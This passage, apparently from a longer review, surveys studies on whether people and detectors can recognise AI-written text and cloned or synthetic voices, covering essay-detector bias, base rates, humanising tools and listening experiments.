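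Paraphrasing had little effect on the readers or the commercial detectors. GPT-4o rewrote its articles one sentence at a time, which reduced the share that Fast-DetectGPT caught from 100 to 57 per cent. But the rewriting did not remove the words GPT-4o uses especially often. When readers correctly identified a paraphrased article, 88 per cent of their explanations mentioned such words, compared with 70 per cent for the original GPT-4o articles.

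For the humanised batch, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would evade a detector using that guidebook. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87 per cent of these articles, while GPT-4o, given the same guidebook, caught 3 per cent. The four readers must have noticed things that were not in the guidebook, or applied its advice with more judgement than GPT-4o did. They found the task harder, though, and Reader 1 flagged 23 per cent of the human articles in this batch.

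### What the practised readers noticed

GPT-4o sorted the readers' explanations into categories, which could overlap. The most common were:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What readers associated with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Repeated patterns, such as lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Almost no errors, and few dashes or ellipses |
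| Originality | 24% | Safe writing with little humour or surprise |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound alike and match the article's style |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

Some clues were very specific. Only Reader 1 noticed that about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah. Other readers observed that journalists keep writing "says", while the models tend to use alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

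The four less experienced readers used rules much like those that misled Jakesch and colleagues' participants. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine and expected people to write more grammatically than models. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

Even practised readers can rely on a rule that fails with some models. Reader 3 treated contractions, slang and words such as "just" as signs of a human. This did not hurt accuracy on GPT-4o or Claude, but o1-pro wrote less formally, and Reader 3 caught 17 per cent of its ordinary articles and none of the humanised ones. Reader 2 depended heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, which may be why they caught fewer of Claude's articles. But Reader 2 also flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the same batch, which unfamiliarity with Claude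 does not explain.

### How far five readers generalise

Russell and colleagues chose their five readers by testing them, although the paper's title gives the impression that people who often write with ChatGPT are generally good detectors. One reader had done very well in a pilot study. To find more, the researchers recruited ten people who often used language models, had edited machine text and had a professional background in writing or editing. These recruits first judged five articles that most of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the first batch of 60, where four of them reached the required 90 per cent.

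Only four of ten well-qualified recruits met the standard, although some of those who failed the short, difficult test might have done well on ordinary articles. Readers also had to do well on the first batch to be included, which inflates the scores for that batch. The other four batches are a fairer test, and the majority vote was right on 239 of those 240 articles. This is good evidence that these five people were skilled as a group, but not of how common such skill is.

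Other studies give mixed evidence on whether experience helps. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but experience gave no consistent advantage in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, people who reported more technical knowledge were no more accurate. Those experiments took place before ChatGPT was widely available, when few people had read much machine text.

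The articles were also all professionally edited American non-fiction, and the machine articles came from models that newer ones have since replaced. Readers who keep using new models may learn to recognize their writing too, but someone relying on a list of words from 2024 could easily do worse. Careful reading is also slow. The five readers managed 8 to 12 articles an hour, so a panel could help check a disputed essay or news story but not a large website.

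### A Japanese survey and a count of style

Stylometry identifies authors by counting features of their style. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that stylometry separated human and machine texts almost perfectly, while members of the public did no better than chance. The human texts were 100 comments that Japanese citizens had sent to government consultations. Seven systems, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini, each wrote 50 more comments from a title and a role such as "general citizen".

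Zaitsu and colleagues counted three kinds of feature in each comment:

- function words, such as particles and conjunctions, along with punctuation marks;
- pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a particle;
- phrase patterns, in which the program keeps the function words but replaces each content word with its part of speech.

They gave these counts to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 449 comments, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until it had classified all 450. It made one mistake, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Always answering "machine" would have scored 78 per cent on this unbalanced set, but the results stayed strong when the researchers used equal numbers of human and machine comments. All the machine comments came from simple prompts. In earlier work by some of the same researchers,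 accuracy fell to about 90 per cent when the prompt included an example to imitate.

For the survey, 403 people each read one comment from each of the seven systems and one by a human. They judged the machine comments to be machine-made 44 per cent of the time, and the human comment 48 per cent of the time. According to the paper's text, 31.5 per cent recognised the human comment as human, but its table gives 182 people, or 45 per cent. Excluding undecided answers, about half the judgements were correct for both kinds of comment.

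This result is weak evidence about differences between particular systems. Only 26 per cent of people recognised the comment by o1 as machine-made, compared with 43 per cent for the one by GPT-4o. The researchers take this as evidence that more advanced models are more deceptive, but they tested only one comment from each system, so the subject or wording of a single text could explain the difference. The result for human writing also depends on one citizen's comment, however many people read it.

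Participants explained their verdicts by citing phrasing, word endings, conjunctions and punctuation. The classifier counted some of the same features, so participants were looking at useful evidence, but they lacked the labelled examples from which the classifier had learned. Zaitsu and colleagues did not compare participants by how often they used language models, so it is unknown whether frequent users, like the five readers in Russell and colleagues' study, would have done better.

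### Short stories

Readers of fiction face a similar difficulty. In *Bot or not*, published by Cambridge University Press in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told readers whether a human or an AI had written the story, but what they said was sometimes false, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

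*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher. They liked the AI stories most when they wrongly believed a person had written them, according to *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (Il Foglio, 2026).

The higher ratings suggest that readers noticed some difference between the stories, even though they could not reliably tell which ones a machine had written. Jakesch and colleagues' raters also responded to differences that other readers failed to use. But three stories of each kind are too few to show how human and machine fiction differ in general, because one especially good or bad story could change the average.

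### Suspicion outside the laboratory

Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn from sale after being accused of using AI. Such accusations can be partly true, because many people write with a model's help.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detection tool would check their work. Other people then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which one was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54 per cent of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured.

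Tabach concludes that the judges picked up on something the measurements missed. The evidence for this is weak because the statistical test treated all 1,999 choices as independent, although they concerned only 41 pieces. Two or three unusually convincing pieces by warned writers could have produced the whole difference. Most submissions in both groups also copied the chatbot's answers almost word for word, so neither piece in a typical pair was a good example of human writing.

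*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examines suspicions that readers raised without being asked, using 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. By this measure, 4.4 per cent of the reviews raised the suspicion. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 did so, as did 5.7 per cent of reviews of gardening books.

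Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" just as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others gave evidence, such as pasted ChatGPT answers, artificial-looking illustrations or an author who did not seem to exist. An experiment that shows people only a passage of text leaves out clues such as the illustrations and the author's identity, so it may underestimate what a suspicious buyer can discover.

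These reviews cannot show how accurate the suspicions were, because nobody knows which books AI had written. If AI had written all the books about generative AI, the critical reviewers would have missed it in about 65 per cent of their reviews. If it had written none of them, the 13 reviews that voiced suspicion (35 per cent) would be false accusations. Reviewers who didn't mention AI had also not necessarily judged the book to be human-written, since they may never have considered the question or may not have cared. Running a detector on the books would show how often it agreed with the reviewers, but not which was right when they disagreed.

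## Student essays: false accusations and missed machine text

Researchers can measure how often detectors falsely accuse students by running them on essays they know students wrote and counting every flag as a mistake. Nobody could check the book reviewers' suspicions this way, because nobody knew which books AI had written. When a school uses a detector, such a mistake can lead to a failing grade or a disciplinary hearing. More than 16,000 institutions were already using Turnitin to find plagiarism when it began flagging AI-generated writing in April 2023, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023).

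### Seven early detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven popular detectors on human-written essays. They used 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an exam for non-native speakers of English, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5 per cent of the eighth-graders' essays.

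All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays as machine-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most. They must have shared a weakness, so a second detector's agreement was weak evidence that the first was right.

The detectors probably erred because they treated predictable wording as a sign of machine text. Most of them were built on GPT-2, and the 18 essays that they all flagged had lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, than the others. Second-language writers often use a narrower vocabulary, which lowers perplexity. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity,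 even after the researchers adjusted for review scores.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61 to 12 per cent, so editing by an AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. The new words were less predictable, and changing a few words can noticeably raise a text's perplexity. Suppose ChatGPT replaces 10 words in every 100 with words that are each ten times less probable, and the other words stay as predictable as before. Perplexity depends on the average log probability, so it rises by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. This would raise an essay's perplexity from 20 to about 25, which may be enough to pass a detector's threshold for human writing.

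The researchers also did the reverse, asking ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays. The share flagged rose from 5 to 57 per cent. ChatGPT had now edited both sets, but the detectors flagged the American essays much more often than before and the other set much less often, so they were responding to the vocabulary and not to ChatGPT's involvement.

These editing experiments are stronger evidence than the original comparison between the two groups because they compared each essay with another version of itself. The TOEFL candidates and the American pupils differed in age, country and assignment as well as first language, and the comparison included only 179 essays.

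### Larger tests of bias

Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with essays from the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. According to Schnell, they built detectors specifically for these essays, using perplexity and other linguistic features. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

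Using perplexity therefore does not always make a detector unfair. A detector trained on essays from one exam can learn how predictable the human candidates' writing tends to be, and can use other features to distinguish it from machine text. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on writers who may have been unlike those in the detectors' training data.

Exam essays are also an unusually easy case. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that the questions and time limits are fixed and that examiners have many genuine answers for comparison. Hao co-wrote the GRE study and works at ETS, which runs both the GRE and TOEFL.

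Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. About a quarter of the essays were by pupils still learning English. Most of the detectors were more likely to rate these pupils' essays as machine-made, but the effect was usually small. The table shows six of the detectors. The AUC comes from a separate test on human and machine essays, and a positive gap means that English learners' essays had a higher average score for being machine-made:

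| Detector | AUC on school essays | Gap for English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.99 | +0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.95 | +0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | +0.010 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | +0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.48 | +0.180 |
| Zippy | 0.26 | +0.135 |

The three detectors with large gaps were also poor at recognising machine text. The other 13 had gaps below 0.05. Across all the characteristics they studied, Stowe and colleagues found that more accurate detectors tended to be less biased.

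They also used a regression to separate the effect of being an English learner from those of sex, ethnicity, family income, essay length and perplexity. Being an English learner made a substantial difference for four detectors. Controlling for perplexity could hide some of the bias that Liang and colleagues described, because it removes any effect that works through perplexity. The gaps in the table include that effect and are still small for the best detectors.

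Seven detectors were significantly more likely to misclassify essays by non-White English learners, while only one was for White English learners. Stowe and colleagues interpret this as a sign that race matters. But the non-White group had 9,443 essays and the White group had 1,221, and a gap of the same size is much harder to establish with fewer essays. The difference between seven and one may therefore partly reflect group size.

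The pupils in this study all attended American schools and wrote the same kind of essay, which removes several of the differences between Liang and colleagues' two groups. Most of the detectors were also newer. But a large bias is still possible with some detectors and writers. A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a median false positive rate of 56 per cent for non-native students and 3 per cent for native speakers across six experiments. A university would need to test its detector on its own students' essays to know which of these results applies.

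### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

Early detectors also missed a lot of machine text. *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 study in which ChatGPT answered questions from 32 university courses. GPTZero missed 32 per cent of the answers and OpenAI's own classifier missed 49 per cent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Commercial detectors have improved greatly since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an old RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's text. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels and news to blogs, résumés and reviews. Four language models each wrote a matching set. The researchers chose the threshold for each detector and type of text that best separated the human and machine passages. The table gives the range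 of error rates across types of text and, for missed passages, across the four language models:

| Type of text | Error | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long: novels and résumés (about 800–1,000 words) | Human text flagged | 0% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.5% |
| | Machine text missed | 0% | 0–0.6% | 0–3.2% |
| Medium: news and blogs (about 200–460 words) | Human text flagged | 0–0.1% | 0–0.3% | 0.5–1.0% |
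| | Machine text missed | 0–1.0% | 0–2.1% | 0–4.5% |
| Short: reviews (about 80–130 words) | Human text flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1.7–2.2% | 1.0–2.4% |
| | Machine text missed | 0–2.0% | 0–4.5% | 0.5–7.0% |

The old RoBERTa classifier flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of the human passages, depending on the type of text. The commercial detectors did worse on passages under 50 words. GPTZero missed up to 44 per cent of one model's very short news passages and Pangram missed up to 22 per cent, although that group seems to have had only nine passages.

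Jabarian and Imas also asked how much machine text each detector would catch if a school or company allowed it to flag at most 0.5 per cent of human passages. The table shows the share of machine passages missed under this limit:

| Generator | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.4% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 100% |
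| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 0.8% | 100% |

Pangram was the only product that met the limit and caught nearly all the text from every generator. GPTZero's result makes it look much less accurate than it was. It gave about 14 human passages the same very high score as most machine passages, and the limit allowed only about 10, so any threshold strict enough to meet the limit also missed most machine passages. With a limit of 1 per cent, GPTZero missed between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent of machine passages.

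The researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes the results slightly too favourable. None of the passages were student essays, so the study does not show how these products classify second-language writers' work.

The research organisation Epoch AI independently tested the versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, that were available in June 2026. The test included 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 per cent, and 16 of those were fiction. All three detectors caught at least 99 per cent of the passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from basic prompts.

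When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10 per cent of the passages, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. All three missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing. A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate of about 0.6 per cent, and professional authors' writing may be easier to recognise as human than students' writing.

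### New generators, subjects and languages

A detector that does well on one kind of text can fail on another. Stowe and colleagues tested Desklib and E5-lora, then the two best publicly available detectors on the leaderboard of RAID, a large benchmark of machine-made text. On school essays, Desklib's AUC was 0.99 and E5-lora's was 0.36, so E5-lora usually rated human essays as more machine-like than machine ones. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found that neural classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.994 on the kind of text they were trained on. All of them did worse on another kind, and no detector in the study worked reliably across both subjects and generators.

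Detectors can miss essays by a new generator even within a single exam. Hao had seven OpenAI models answer two GRE questions and trained a separate detector for each model, using perplexity measured with GPT-2. Each detector worked very well on essays by its own model. Detectors for GPT-4 and several similar models also worked on essays by the others in that group, with AUCs above 0.8, but performed poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays by all seven models worked very well on all of them. Promptly adding examples from new generators to the training data can therefore keep detectors accurate, though this experiment used only two questions and 200 human essays.

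Mathematical writing is harder for commercial detectors. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (*SnapJudge*, 2026) removed proofs from research papers and had leading language models write replacements. Pangram 4, a newer version than the one Epoch AI tested, identified 36 per cent of the replacements when given the original typesetting code and 32 per cent when given text extracted from the PDF, in which extraction had garbled many formulas.

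Much of this failure came from Pangram's usual threshold, which was too high for this kind of writing and led it to label too many proofs "human". Its scores still ranked the proofs fairly well. When Huang and colleagues chose a new threshold that flagged only 0.1 per cent of human passages, Pangram caught 88 per cent of the proofs from the code and 66 per cent from the extracted text. Detectors that the researchers trained on mathematical papers caught about 94 per cent from the code and 92 per cent from images of the page.

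In other languages, too, a detector's verdict can depend on how someone produced the text. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had models write Russian texts on the same tasks with differently worded instructions, then scored the texts with four methods. With the changed instructions, the texts scored as less machine-like on three methods but more machine-like on the fourth, a language model acting as a judge. In another case, changing the formatting but not the words reversed a confident verdict. Kirichenko also describes an earlier Russian test in which a classifier was 99 per cent accurate on freely generated text but only 62 per cent accurate on machine translations.

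### Rewritten text

Some companies sell tools that rewrite machine text to make it look human. Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine passages through one of these tools. Pangram then missed at most 5 per cent of any type of passage, Originality.ai up to 21 per cent, and GPTZero between 26 and 77 per cent.

Rewriting does not always make text harder to detect. For Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, language models produced new versions of 92 passages from US government agencies, and an open rewriting model then revised those versions. The researchers measured how well five detectors could separate each set from the human originals:

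| Detector | AUC before rewriting | AUC after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa detector | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Rewriting made the text somewhat harder for Jev and RADAR to detect but easier for the other three detectors. Jev is a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers to a question, and RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program. Before rewriting, the other three had done little better than chance, or worse. This may be because the drafts were unusual. The language models had been instructed to keep the facts of the human text but use long sentences, abstract nouns and stock connecting phrases. Wang and colleagues warn that results on such drafts may not apply to text that a model writes from scratch.

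Jev's high AUC would not make it safe to use on students. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24 per cent of the human originals as AI.

The same study examined 11 commercial rewriting tools. Seven commercial detectors gave the rewritten texts an average probability of being human that ranged from 13 per cent for one tool to 96 per cent for another. Each tool also changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in between 35 and 65 per cent of the documents that contained any.

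### Essays with two authors

Most tests use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, but a student may ask a model for an outline, paste in one generated paragraph, or have it correct the grammar of a finished draft. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* calls the division into human and AI text "excessively dualistic". A school can't say whether a flag on such an essay is a mistake until it decides which kinds of help it allows.

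Light editing can change a detector's verdict. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment on letters written by people. Detectors classified 97 to 100 per cent of the originals as human, but flagged 75 to 85 per cent after ChatGPT had polished them. ChatGPT's edits had the opposite effect on the TOEFL essays. Both results can be right because the writers and instructions differed, but a student who asks a model for help with wording can't know whether the edits will make a detector more or less likely to flag the essay.

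Detector scores also depend on which model revised the text. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero gave human-written abstracts an average AI probability of 56 per cent after Gemini 2.0 Pro had improved them, but 20 per cent after OpenAI's o1 had. Two students who get the same kind of help from different products could therefore receive different verdicts.

Detectors do no better at finding the machine-written parts of a joint text. Kirichenko describes a study of 1,445 texts that people wrote with a model. In almost half of them, the writing switched between person and model every three sentences or fewer on average, so a detector had very little text to judge at a time. The best method reached a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true authorship. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors also did poorly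 on these texts when people had edited the model's sentences.

Hao concludes that no general method can reliably identify mixed texts. A partial exception is an exam with a few fixed questions. Examiners can generate, say, 200 machine answers to each question in advance and look for long overlaps with what candidates submit. This would not work for coursework because the range of topics is too wide.

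### How many flags are correct

A detector's error rates do not tell a teacher how likely a flagged essay is to be machine-made. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted essays that are machine-made. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95 per cent of machine essays and correctly clears 95 per cent of human ones. Suppose that it checks 10,000 essays, of which 1 per cent are machine-written:

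- It flags 95 of the 100 machine essays.
- It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 human essays, which is 495.
- Of the 590 flagged essays, only 95 are machine-written, or 16 per cent.

If half of the essays are machine-written, the same detector flags 4,750 of them and 250 human essays, so 95 per cent of its flags are correct. The table adds three other cases, all with a detector that catches 95 per cent of machine essays:

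| Machine-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| 1% | 61% | 95 | 6,039 | 1.5% |

The last row uses the false positive rate that Liang and colleagues found for TOEFL essays. The fourth row shows that even the strict limit in Jabarian and Imas's study would leave about a third of flags wrong if machine-written essays were rare. They may not be rare, since *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that they are common in applications. But a school seldom knows its own base rate, and it can't simply use the share of essays its detector flags. In the first row, that share is 5.9 per cent, almost six times the true figure.

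False flags also add up over a student's time at university. With a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, a student who submits 40 essays has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose normal style resembles machine text is likely to be flagged repeatedly, while most others never are.

Some detectors report a percentage, such as "98% AI-generated", which looks like the probability that a machine wrote the essay. Schnell warns that it may instead be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-made. Even a true probability would hold only for a particular base rate of machine-written essays, and the rate in the teacher's class may differ.

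### What teachers can add

A teacher's impression of the text alone may add very little. Stowe and colleagues asked three expert judges to distinguish human essays in the study's collection from continuations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the essays' opening words. The judges were right 49, 45 and 53 per cent of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Most of the detectors did better than chance on essays from the same source, but the comparison is indirect because other models wrote the machine essays in that test.

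When the detector in Schnell's example flags an essay, it multiplies the odds that the essay is machine-made by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Suspicion from a judge who is right 53 per cent of the time, and who doesn't favour either answer, multiplies them by about 1.1. The five practised readers of articles described earlier would raise the odds far more, but they had passed a test of their skill, and most teachers have never taken one.

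Stowe and colleagues found no significant bias in the three judges and suggest that people may be less biased than detectors. This is weak evidence, because each judge saw few essays from each group. One judge's verdicts differed by 0.18 between richer and poorer pupils, which was not statistically significant even though it was as large as the biggest gap any detector showed for English learners.

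Teachers may also miss machine text because they are not looking for it. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers secretly added ChatGPT's exam answers to the normal marking. The markers almost never reported a problem and gave the answers grades at least as good as the students'. But good writing can also raise suspicion. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that the Technical University of Munich rejected an application essay as "too well written" and that a court upheld the decision.

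Teachers can do more than read the finished text. They can compare an essay with work the student wrote in class, ask for earlier drafts, or ask the student to explain the argument, which makes the judgement interactive rather than passive. Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which a professor at the University of California, Davis, accused a student, and several detectors, including GPTZero, supported the accusation. The university dropped the case after the student produced the document's editing history.

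Exam software can record this kind of evidence automatically. Hao explains that people composing a text pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise, while people copying out a finished text do this much less. These records show how the student entered the text, which no detector can determine from the essay itself, but they exist only if the student worked in a program that kept them.

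## Synthetic speech and cloned voices

A recording gives a judge more evidence than a transcript because it includes the voice. Listeners can notice an odd rhythm, a missing breath or a slipping accent, and they can compare the voice with one they know. A detector can measure acoustic details that people can't hear. Whether listeners or detectors do better depends on the method used to make the fake speech and on whether the detector's training included similar examples.

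### How programs produce a voice

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the standard text-to-speech system as a chain of three parts:

1. A front end brings the text closer to speech, for example by writing "£1.99" out in words and working out pronunciations.
2. An acoustic model predicts how the speech should sound. Its output is often a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment.
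3. A waveform generator turns the prediction into audio.

The same text can be spoken in different ways. A speaker can stress any of the three words in "I like apples", and an average of the three versions would not sound like a real person. Recent systems therefore pick one plausible version at random, which makes their speech more natural but less predictable. Many of them also work much like text generators, representing speech as a sequence of tokens and predicting each token from the text and the speech so far.

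To clone a voice, a developer can train a system further on recordings of the target speaker or give it a short sample to continue. VALL-E, a system trained on 50,000 hours of speech, needs only a three-second sample. It also copies the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room, but King notes that it could not reproduce Scottish accents. Voice conversion, a related method, makes a recording of one person sound like another person saying the same words.

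### What detectors measure

Speech detectors often work on very short stretches of sound. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple one that cuts a recording into overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds and measures the energy in 20 frequency bands. It then compares these measurements with patterns learned from human and synthetic speech. Other detectors are neural networks that take the raw waveform as input. Both kinds can respond to faint traces of the waveform generator that don't affect how natural the speech sounds.

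Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of human recordings it wrongly flags equals the share of synthetic ones it misses. A detector with an EER of 5 per cent flags 5 per cent of human recordings and misses 5 per cent of synthetic ones at that threshold. Random guessing gives an EER of 50 per cent.

Researchers can find this threshold only because they know which test recordings are synthetic. A bank that screens phone calls has to choose a threshold in advance. If it wants to flag fewer than 5 per cent of its genuine customers, it will miss more than 5 per cent of the fakes.

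### Real or synthetic?

In listening experiments, researchers may ask people whether a recording is real, whether two recordings are of the same person, or how natural a voice sounds. The same clip can score well on one of these questions and badly on another.

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) asked 529 people to pick out synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Each language had one female speaker, and the fakes came from VITS, a text-to-speech model trained on that speaker's recordings. People who heard one clip at a time identified 73 per cent of the fakes and 68 per cent of the real clips. Results did not differ significantly between the languages. Hearing five labelled fakes beforehand raised confidence-weighted accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, and people who replayed the clips more often did no better.

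Other participants heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and picked the fake 86 per cent of the time. By the usual signal detection calculation, judging clips in pairs would by itself raise accuracy to only about 78 per cent. The rest of the gain probably came from hearing the same words in both versions, which someone answering a suspicious phone call can't do.

Listeners said they based their judgments on pauses, intonation, pronunciation and speed. They mentioned the same features whether they were right or wrong, so they were noticing differences between clips without knowing whether those differences indicated a human or a synthetic voice. English speakers mentioned breathing more often, while Mandarin speakers more often mentioned rhythm and fluency.

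### Is it the same person?

A cloned voice has to sound both human and like a particular person. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls from a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary election. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 people. Separate groups of listeners judged the voices' identity and whether they were real.

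For identity, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the speaker was the same. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person":

| Pair of clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

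Another 300 people heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67 per cent of the real clips and 61 per cent of the clones. The clones were therefore good likenesses, but listeners could still detect them slightly better than chance. Someone who accepts a clone as the right person's voice has not necessarily judged it to be real, especially if the possibility of a clone has never come up.

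A human impersonator can also fail to convince listeners. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found that people recognised fabricated political speeches more easily when the audio came from a voice actor than when it came from a text-to-speech program. Because the actor's voice was human, an accurate detector of synthetic speech would not flag it.

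Barrington and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether a voice was real when clips were longer or unscripted. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips, 77 per cent for unscripted ones and 83 per cent for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips still tended to be longer, so the follow-up could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, but their listeners heard only recordings and could not ask any, so this advice is untested.

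Every listener correctly classified six clips, all of which were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". But background noise did not help listeners across the whole set. It is an unreliable cue because a forger can add noise to a clone, and a genuine caller may be in a quiet room.

### Can a clone sound more real than a person?

Some studies of generated faces have found that people call them human more often than they do photographs of real people, an effect known as hyperrealism. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in speech. They used 40 human recordings, clones of the same 40 speakers, and 40 invented voices from ElevenLabs that matched the speakers' gender and accent but copied nobody. Three groups of 50 British listeners heard different combinations, and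 the table shows how often they called each kind of voice human:

| Voices in the test | Human recordings | Clones | Invented voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and invented | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could usually recognise the invented voices but could barely tell clones from recordings. Their average d′ for clones was 0.10 when they heard only clones and recordings, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.13 when they also heard invented voices. Overall, they showed no hyperrealism, the tendency to judge synthetic voices as more real than human ones. They rated some individual clones as more real than the originals, but each voice spoke only one sentence.

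These listeners did worse with clones than the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study, and how the clips were prepared may explain much of the gap. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech and replaced any that had obvious flaws. They also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, including the human ones. This stopped listeners from relying on recording faults, but it also removed cues that a real speaker would normally provide.

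The human recordings were identical in all three tests, yet the share that listeners called human ranged from 62 to 81 per cent. Listeners doubted real voices more when the fakes were convincing than when they were poor, so their verdict on a real recording depends partly on the other recordings in the test.

### Naturalness ratings

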